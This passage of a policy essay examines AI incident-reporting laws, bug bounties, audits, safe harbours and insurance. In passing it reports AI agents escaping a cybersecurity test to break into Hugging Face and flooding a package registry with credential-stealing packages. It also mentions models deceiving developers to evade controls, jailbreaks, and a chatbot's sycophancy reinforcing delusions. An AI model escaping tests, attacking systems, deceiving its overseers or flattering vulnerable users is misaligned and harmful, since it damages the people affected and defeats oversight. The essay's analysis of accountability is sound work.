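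The duty for powerful models has been in force since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. It is presumed to cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A suicide or psychotic breakdown that a chatbot helped cause could therefore qualify, but a model's known tendency to encourage delusions would not count until someone was seriously harmed.

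*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the research institute LawAI, applies the definition to a recent case. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 700 AI agents took part in the attack. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU, but it isn't clear that the company had to, because nobody was hurt and lawyers generally take "property" in the definition to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding.

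OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded the package registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. If a company decides for itself whether an unclear definition applies, it will tend to report the incidents that are already public.

California's SB 53 has a still higher threshold. A law firm's summary, Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), lists what counts as a critical safety incident:

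- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage)
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply before anyone is hurt, and LawAI points out that a developer can't judge with confidence whether it has been met. Developers would often not have to report a foreign government's theft of a model. The report can be brief, but it has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the model was in internal use. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

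SB 53 does include one earlier warning. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But this gives developers a reason to assess less, since they would then have less to report. The same incentive weakens other duties to disclose test results.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has much the same definitions as SB 53, but a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by leaving the question with a committee, as GM's staff did for years.

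The first version of New York's law was stricter. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) and its copy of the earlier text. Developers would also have had to report events such as a model's escape or a failure of its controls if they were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Legislators replaced that version in 2026 before it took effect. The new one drops the ban on deployment and caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

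New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's new AI office opened a registration portal in November for large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue), according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

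These laws may soon change. Illinois has enacted a third one, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover events like the break-in at Hugging Face. By early December he was planning another order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would replace all three states' incident-reporting rules with federal ones, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July post on the forum LessWrong.

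None of the three American definitions would have covered the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because a sycophantic chatbot harms people one at a time. Under a duty like section 15(b), the reporting period would have begun no later than that May, when OpenAI publicly acknowledged the risks to mental health, and arguably earlier, when its staff first discussed the problem on Slack.

LawAI recommends that California require developers to report dangerous events whether or not they cause harm, near misses, and anything else the developer believes is material to public safety or health. That last category might cover an update that makes a model sycophantic. LawAI would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting them by failing to look for them.

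### Secrecy, penalties and too many reports

New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. California plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries from 2027, and New York will send its summaries to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028. Keeping the reports confidential protects companies, but it also makes them more willing to report.

Suppose a report in the running example became public and raised the chance of payment from 0.1 to 0.3. The company's expected liability would grow by $12 million a month. A $1 million fine for not reporting is less than the company would save by staying silent for three days. The $17.15 million maximum for consumer products equals about six weeks' savings. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue could exceed the savings from two years of silence, if the company was sure of being caught. If fines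 are small, companies may report only if their reports are kept secret.

The surgical staplers show the harm that keeping reports secret can do. If a regulator keeps reports secret, it has to be able to act on them itself or warn the people at risk. The New York State Senate's text lets the state's AI office pass reports to other government bodies but doesn't provide for alerts to deployers or users.

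A broader duty could also produce more reports than anyone can read. In a single week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a rule requiring a separate report on each person would generate 560,000 reports for that week. Most would describe people who would have been ill even if they had not used ChatGPT.

Early-warning reports like those for cars might handle this better. A chatbot provider could report each quarter how often conversations showed signs of distress, broken down by model version. A doubling from 0.07% to 0.14% after an update would stand out, and nobody would need to prove what had caused any one person's breakdown. The regulator would have to set the counting method, since a provider could otherwise lower its rate by redefining distress. The regulator would also need staff who could tell whether a rise came from a bad update or from a change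 in who was using the product.

California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, creates a limited reporting duty. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report annually how many times they referred users to crisis services. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a company that gets better at spotting people in danger will report more referrals.

### Users and deployers

A deployer can sometimes protect a particular patient from a wrong answer, which regulators and investors can't do. Under the EU AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must state how accurate it is and describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This requirement covers known defects directly and applies before anyone is hurt, but it is also subject to the postponement. Providers of general-purpose models must already give companies that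 build on those models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations.

These duties would help a clinic decide whether to use a chatbot, but they don't ensure that its patients learn about the defects. A clinic that has read that 3% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous must also decide what to do about a defect it now knows about.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in it. Many providers publish much more in their system cards. No generally applicable American rule requires them to include how often a model invents facts or flatters its users.

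### Reports from outsiders

Users and researchers often find flaws that a provider has missed or hasn't disclosed. Software companies encourage such reports through bug bounties, which pay people for finding security holes. AI companies run them too, but the rules favour some flaws over others. Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies of AI vendors accepted each type:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
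| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small because only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Still, vendors nearly always accept reports about theft of their models or customers' data, and mostly reject reports about what the model says to its users. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in securities filings, where companies mainly disclosed risks to themselves.

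Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty rewards partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". That reasoning suits a security team, whose job is to stop one person from attacking another, but it makes less sense when a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions, because the user is the person harmed. A bounty programme may be the wrong place for such reports, but then the company needs another channel, such as those Google and a few other companies have for abuse or safety problems.

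Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to report it several times. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and found forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most did not ask for the details a developer needs to reproduce a problem, such as the exact version of the model and whether the person used it through the developer's website or another company's product. Many of the researchers consulted for the paper didn't know where to report a flaw.

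FLARE-AI is a single form that can send a report to many recipients. It accepts any kind of flaw, including one that hasn't hurt anyone yet. The person reporting first states whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. The three answers determine the remaining questions, only six of which are required. The system then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients, such as the developer, a security agency and a public incident database. The person reporting chooses which of them receive it.

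Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of the system with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It doesn't submit reports in the form that regulators require, and it can't make a company accept a report about hallucination. But the person reporting can at least leave a dated copy with a security agency or an incident database.

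Attackers could use the same information. A collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target, which is one reason FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports. With ordinary software, researchers usually give the vendor time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, before they publish. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

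A waiting period works less well for a jailbreak, since Google says it may be infeasible to prevent jailbreaks completely. If no fix is coming, publishing the exact method mainly helps attackers, so a company can reasonably keep it confidential while disclosing how often its safeguards fail. The danger from attackers is a much weaker reason to conceal sycophancy or hallucination, because chatbots flatter users and make up facts without any special technique. People who know how often this happens can protect themselves better.

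## Outside audits, protection for self-reporting, and insurance

A published failure rate helps people only if it is accurate, and the company that publishes it usually chose the test. An outside auditor can check the figure, but may miss what the company already knows if the audit only tests the finished model. OpenAI's test results for HH, for example, were good, and the evidence against it was in a Slack channel.

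To change a decision about a known defect, auditors have to see internal test results and complaints. If the company says it has repaired the fault, the auditors have to test the version that customers are using. An auditor who tested GG when OpenAI brought it back could have reported that it flattered users too. Auditors also have to report to someone who can overrule the managers responsible, and those managers have to expect a consequence for ignoring the report, such as a blocked launch, a lost contract or a higher insurance premium.

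### A proposal for auditing AI developers

A detailed plan for such audits comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes them. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, security, and social effects such as addiction and self-harm, so a sycophantic chatbot would be within their scope. The plan has four levels of assurance:

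| Level | What auditors can use | Time and rough cost | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Several versions of the model, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Samples of test logs, past incidents, release decisions, interviews with staff | Months, $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, problems in systems they didn't sample |
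| 3 | Everything, including the weights and continuing access to internal messages on safety | Several years, several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Auditors at level 1 largely rely on what the company tells them it has found. At level 2 they could have interviewed OpenAI's Model Behavior team and asked why its objections to HH had not stopped the launch. Level 2 is therefore the lowest level at which an auditor is likely to find a defect that the company has documented but not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They did not consider levels 3 and 4 feasible yet. Even $1 million is small compared with the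 $20 million a month that the company in the running example makes from its flawed system.

An accurate audit can still mislead people if the system it examined differs from the one they use. A developer may run dozens of versions of its models and show the auditor only those with the fewest defects. It may also change a filter or a standing instruction after the audit. OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that an annual report would soon have been out of date. Under the proposal, a certificate would state which version and settings it covers, and would lapse if either changed materially.

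Under the proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company or take fees that depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, as Boeing's employees did when they certified its aircraft for the regulator. So at level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

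The proposal is weakest on consequences. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. This would avoid the problem at GM, where warnings stayed in the legal department. But the auditor couldn't stop a release, and the proposed oversight body could discipline only auditors. Pressure on developers would have to come from insurers, from government buyers who insisted on an audit, or from a new law, and the proposal leaves open what that law should say. Existing laws also contain few specific safety standards, so auditors would often check a company against its own promises.

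### Evidence that audits change behaviour

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software that classified faces as male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The software misclassified darker-skinned women most often. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the software again in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

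This is good evidence that publicity can speed up a repair, though not proof. Raji and Buolamwini measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody can tell whether those two companies were also improving. The repair also gave the companies that made it a more accurate product to sell. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users, so a public audit would have to embarrass it much more to have the same effect.

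A follow-up, *Saving Face* (2020), found that the companies' improvements might not extend beyond the published test. Among the tasks it examined, Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing gender, the task outsiders had publicly audited. Similarly, if auditors publish only a hallucination rate, developers may work on hallucination and neglect sycophancy.

The strongest evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to commission pollution audits and normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of 473 factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory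 met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. The auditors were also measuring pollutants against a legal limit, and there is no such limit for flattery by AI systems.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to select or score candidates must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results by sex and race. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

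Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, nearly all of which use software to track applicants. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or carries more weight than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test. Outsiders therefore can't tell which employers without published audits are breaking the law.

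The law also gives employers a reason not to audit. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while an employer that publishes a bad ratio may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it for discrimination. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes its audit.

Audits can miss a problem when applicants' demographic data is missing. In an invented example, 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and only four of them advance. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8 in this way.

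For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, including many auditors. Many auditors had existing ties to the companies they audited, and some employers had assigned the audit to another of their own departments. One auditor said it would be very easy to pick data that gave a client "stellar results", though the auditor would not do it. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split. Auditors also struggled to get data from the vendors that built the tools, because the law puts the duty to audit on the employer. Auditors would have the same problem if a law required a clinic, but not the chatbot's provider, to have its chatbot audited.

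New York's test is also narrow. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed applicants through each stage of a public employment agency in Barcelona. Women were 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of those hired, so an audit of the overall result would have found no significant difference. But women's shortlisting ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs and 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries.

Finally, Groves and colleagues point out that this law doesn't require employers to repair or stop using a tool when an audit shows that it discriminates, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The city has also enforced the duty to publish poorly. Its consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased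 risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, but that may take a while, since the comptroller reported this summer that the city had only partly carried out advice from 2023 on its own use of AI, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

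None of this proves that compulsory audits can't work. New York left out nearly everything that made the Gujarat audits effective.

### What a safe harbour could change

A safe harbour reduces the penalties for a company that finds, reports and corrects its own fault. It is meant for companies that don't look for faults because they are afraid of creating evidence. Without a safe harbour, lawyers can offer legal privilege instead. The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside counsel conduct "a privileged review" of their hiring audits, which helps employers find faults but keeps the findings from everyone else.

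The running example shows roughly how much a safe harbour could do. If the company never looks for the flaw, it makes $14 million a month after expected liability. Suppose it instead tests, reports the result and makes the partial repair, which costs $5 million a month and leaves $20 million of harm. As before, a written report doubles the one-in-ten chance that the company pays damages and triples the amount.

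| What the company does | Monthly result, in millions |
| --- | --- |
| Never looks | $14 |
| Reports and repairs, no safe harbour | $3 |
| Reports and repairs, and pays only exact compensation | $11 |
| Reports and repairs, pays only exact compensation, and victims can't use the report | $13 |

Even the most generous safe harbour leaves the company $1 million a month worse off than if it hadn't looked, because the repair costs more than it saves. So a safe harbour can't replace a duty to test, but it makes the duty much easier to enforce. Under a safe harbour where the company still pays compensation, the penalty for not looking would have to be only $3 million a month instead of $11 million. I think this version is better than one that also keeps the report from victims, because the extra $2 million a month for the company would come from people it has hurt.

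(The table leaves out harm that has already happened. A report would help those victims sue as well, so a company with a long history of harm would need more persuading.)

### How aviation does it

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood how low they could fly and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's.

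The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can describe an incident to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's staff may phone them with questions. The staff then remove their names and send back a dated slip as proof of the report. They alert the FAA and manufacturers to urgent hazards and put anonymised reports in a public database.

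If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it won't fine the person or suspend the licence provided that:

- the person sent the report within ten days
- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the person was unqualified
- the FAA hasn't found another violation by that person in the past five years

This protects only individuals. Companies have a separate programme under which the FAA forgoes a fine if the company reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops it immediately and makes a lasting fix that the agency accepts.

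Southwest Airlines showed in 2007 why a company that reports a violation also has to stop it. The airline told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for more than a week, on 1,451 flights. An FAA supervisor who was friendly with the airline let this happen, and two of the agency's inspectors exposed it. Six of the aircraft had cracks. Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

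A similar rule for AI would exclude the most serious cases covered here. OpenAI, for example, deliberately restored GPT-4o in August 2025, when the fault was already public. A safe harbour would be more useful earlier, when a company has just found a flaw and is deciding whether to write it down. A regulator's promise also does not bind the courts. In 1997 a federal judge in Florida protected an airline's internal safety reports from discovery, but in 2008 a federal judge in Kentucky refused such protection.

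Aviation's system of individual reports is harder to copy. Pilots have a strong reason to report because doing so can protect them from losing their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose but have reason to fear their own managers, so confidentiality would help them more than immunity from a regulator. In a small team, though, a manager may guess who wrote an unsigned report.

The recent proposals on AI are more modest. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for auditors and researchers who test models in good faith, so that a developer can't sue them or close their accounts. They are wary of protecting developers, and warn against giving them broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that NIST, the US government's standards institute, run a voluntary, anonymised database of AI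 incidents modelled on NASA's.

### Who insures AI

Insurers have their own reason to ask about known defects, because they pay for some of the harm. Many haven't been asking. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI, which the industry calls silent coverage. (Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has its own safety standard for AI agents, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. They stand to gain if the market grows.)

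Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 that remove generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own, and by July state regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but doesn't require it to, so a clinic with a chatbot has to check its own policy to see whether the exclusion applies.

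Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, either as an addition to an existing policy or separately. Trout and colleagues found policies with limits of up to $50 million for losses from causes such as hallucinations and leaked data. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot gave wrong answers 5% of the time in that assessment, a policy like this would pay only if the chatbot got worse, so the customer would still bear any losses from the original error rate.

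Deployers may have a bigger gap in their insurance. A fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and three providers account for over 80% of the business market. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that insurers should, for now, exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including its hallucinations. A clinic would then be uninsured against the flaw its provider had documented, although it might still have a claim against the provider.

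### Putting a price on a known defect

The company in the running example expects to pay $6 million a month for the harm it causes, so an insurer that knew everything would charge at least that much. The company still wouldn't bear the full $60 million in harm, because an insurer charges only for what victims will recover. But a premium is due this year, while the managers who chose to keep the defect are still there. A start-up that could never pay a large judgment would also have to pay premiums, if the law or a customer required it to buy enough insurance.

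If the insurer charges the same whatever the company does, the company has even less reason to fix the flaw than if it were uninsured, so insurers need to inspect. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% according to engineers' reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security. On a monthly premium of $6 million, discounts of 40% and 25% would be worth $2.4 million and $1.5 million, too little to pay for a $5 million repair. If the chance of payment rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the premium would be $24 million, and a 25% discount would more than cover the repair. Insurance can therefore pass on the incentive that liability creates, but it adds little where liability is weak.

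Trout and colleagues propose that insurers have customers' systems tested as often as every quarter. The auditor would report any problems, the insurer would help the customer fix them, and the auditor would test again. A customer that didn't fix them would pay more or lose its cover at renewal. New York's hiring audits lack this kind of consequence. However, a company can escape it by going without insurance, which a large provider may be able to afford.

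The evidence that such inspections reduce harm comes from cyber insurance and is mixed. In a survey of German businesses, losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies, compared with 250% across the whole economy. But insurers turn away careless customers, so the insured companies may have been safer to begin with. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security.

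### When the customer hides a defect

American insurers can usually cancel a policy retroactively if the customer gave a false answer that mattered to the decision to insure it. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, told Travelers that it protected its servers with multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password). After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company used this only for its firewall. Travelers sued in 2022, and the company agreed to give up the policy.

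The threat of losing cover gives companies a reason to answer insurers honestly. However, a company that has never tested its chatbot for sycophancy can truthfully say it knows of no problem, so insurers do better to run the tests themselves. Cancelling a policy may also take away the best chance that people hurt by the company have of being compensated.

California bars insurers from paying for wilful harm or punitive damages, so companies there can't insure against the heaviest penalty for a known defect, even if they tell the insurer everything.

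### Lawyers and engineers after an incident

After a cyber attack, the customer typically calls a hotline, and the insurer sends a lawyer, known as a breach coach, from an approved list. The lawyer then brings in the technical investigators. Insurers put a lawyer in charge partly to keep the findings privileged. This doesn't always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach, even though a law firm had overseen the work.

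For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people in the field. They found that lawyers sometimes told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who in the company could see the findings, and often refused to give insurers anything in writing. An insurer may save money on one lawsuit this way, but it learns less about which faults to look for in its other customers.

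Trout and colleagues propose keeping the lawyers for AI incidents and adding engineers who could isolate a faulty system or restore an earlier version while the harm is still happening. They also want insurers to encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. For a chatbot, investigators would reconstruct what the user typed, what the model answered and what caused the failure, such as poor training data or a badly written standing instruction.

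Such a report would help an insurer price the next policy and help the provider fix the model. It could also help victims' lawyers, so companies will resist writing it for the same reason they resist testing. A safe harbour could keep the report out of court, as long as victims could still get the logs and test results behind it.
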